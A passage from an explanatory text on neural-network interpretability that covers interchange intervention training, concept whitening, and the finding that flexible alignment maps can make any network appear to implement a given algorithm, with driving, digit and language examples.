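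The table gives the results of four swaps for three networks that all get every ordinary image right. The merged network reports every reason to stop as a red light.

| "Pedestrian" value copied from | Into | Causal model and correct network | Swapped network | Merged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian only | empty road | stop | go | go |
| red light only | empty road | go | stop | go |
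| empty road | pedestrian only | go | stop | stop |
| empty road | red light only | stop | go | stop |

Swapping only the "pedestrian" output is enough to expose all 26 shortcuts that the driving rule permits, provided all pairs of scenes are used. When the base is an empty road, the copied value alone decides the action, so it has to be right for every source. When the source is an empty road, the copied value is off and the base's "red light" output decides the action, so that output has to be right for every base.

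But the causal model can predict "stop" for the first swap only if someone has labeled the source image as showing a pedestrian. If nobody knows the intended concept values and the designer uses the network's own readings instead, the pedestrian is entered into the causal model as a red light. The causal model then predicts "go", and the swapped network passes this test and every other one. With a fixed reasoning layer, as in the driving example, interchange training therefore needs the same information as concept supervision and rules out the same shortcuts.

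It has an advantage in networks that also learn the reasoning. Such a network can represent a concept correctly but ignore it, or leak information about one concept through another concept's units. Ordinary concept labels may not reveal either fault, but copying the units can change the output in a way the causal model doesn't predict.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which a network computes "A and B" correctly for all four inputs. One hidden unit is supposed to stand for A and the other for B, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. The A unit is 0.45 when only A is true, and the B unit is 0.5 when only B is true. When both are true, each value rises by 0.05 and the sum is 1.05. A swap that combines the A unit's value from the A-only input with the B unit's value from the B-only input gives a sum of only 0.95, so the network outputs "false" although both variables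 are now true. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the *interchange accuracy*, the share of swaps with the predicted output, is 81.25%. One training step raised this accuracy to 100%.

### Results of interchange training

The clearest test used grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training set left out certain digits in certain positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, and the test set included them. Geiger and colleagues compared several ways of using the known digits and reported the test set results in percent.

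| Training | Right answers | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| answers only | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| answers and digit labels | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| extra images made by exchanging digits | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| interchange training | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| interchange training and digit labels | 96.01 | 96.64 |
| interchange training within each position only | 0.09 | 16.88 |

Digit labels alone didn't help, even though the network learned to make the digits readable from the same units. But the last row suggests that much of the gain came from swaps between positions. These swaps put the activation for a 1 into the top-right position, where training images never had one, so they supplied the missing cases. Exchanging parts of the images supplied similar cases and worked almost as well.

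A language task separates the two effects better. The network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training on extra recombined sentences gave perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy, so the usual test score did not show that the network's mechanism differed from the intended one. Interchange training brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%.

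The method was less successful on a third task, in which the network follows commands in a grid. For movements in a direction absent from training, answers-only training scored 0.00%, interchange training 0.26%, and interchange training with concept labels 14.72%. On new combinations involving colour, concept labels alone scored 76.91%, slightly better than the 74.12% for interchange training alone.

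The choice of units matters too. Geiger and colleagues found that choosing units close to the output didn't work on the digit task. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for patients with type 1 diabetes, warns that different assignments of variables to units can give different results.

### Concept whitening

*Concept whitening* constrains where a layer represents a concept without specifying the concept's function. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replace one of an image network's normalisation layers with a layer that removes correlations between its axes and aligns some of them with known concepts. They report that this doesn't reduce accuracy.

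The known concepts again provide the grounding. Requiring the axes to be uncorrelated conflicts with many axioms. If nothing is both a dog and a cat, for example, the two concepts are negatively correlated. If 20% of images show a dog, 30% show a cat and none show both, the covariance is 0 − 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.06. The values along two uncorrelated axes therefore can't both equal the true concept values in these images, although the axes can still point roughly towards dogs and cats.

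### Maps that make any network fit

Researchers testing whether a trained network implements an algorithm often don't know which units to swap. They can instead train an invertible *alignment map* that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap the coordinates assigned to a variable, and translate the result back into activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, then under certain conditions the network can be aligned with any algorithm that solves the same task.

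The reason is that the map can do the algorithm's work. Suppose a network stops correctly but has no separate variable for pedestrians. If its activations are different for every image, the map can use them to identify the image and record whether it shows a pedestrian. After a swap, the map can determine what the algorithm would output and choose an activation that makes the rest of the network output the same. The network then appears to use a "pedestrian" variable that exists only in the map. The theorem depends on five conditions:

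- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer gives two inputs the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost always holds for newly initialised transformers, the usual kind of language model, if one ignores rounding.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
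- The network solves the task.

The result also covers only swaps between activations that come from actual inputs or from earlier swaps of this kind. Merging concepts offers limited protection because of the second condition. If the merged driving network gives identical activations for a pedestrian and a red light, no map can separate them. But if one activation is 0.98 and the other 0.99, a flexible enough map can treat them as different concepts.

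Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps and found good fits even where the last condition fails. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm determines which name appears twice and outputs the other. In Pythia, a family of language models, only the two larger of the tested sizes learned to do this. But flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

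Interchange accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences were absent from the map's training data, though in the other experiments the maps worked on new examples similar to those used in training. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data. Testing a map on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard.

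### Keeping the maps simple

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can do little of an algorithm's work themselves. A rotation can still find the right concepts in the swapped driving network by exchanging its two outputs. This is reasonable because that network does distinguish pedestrians from red lights. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map fitted throughout training. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the model represents the concept linearly. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these may learn part of the task.

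Whether linear maps are enough is an empirical question. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But small networks trained to repeat sequences have non-linear representations that a linear map would miss.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can also combine causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk came from maps that could do more than rotate the activations, but searches limited to rotations found nothing meaningful on harder tasks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that locating an algorithm's variables in a network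 requires more than agreement under interventions. The network's variables must also be divided into separate blocks, each of which determines the value of one variable in the algorithm.

Interchange intervention training doesn't require searching for a map if the designer chooses the units before training and copies their activations directly. A network then passes only if those units have the stated effect on its output, so it can't pass because of a cleverly chosen map. This requires the designer to supply the intended concept values in advance.
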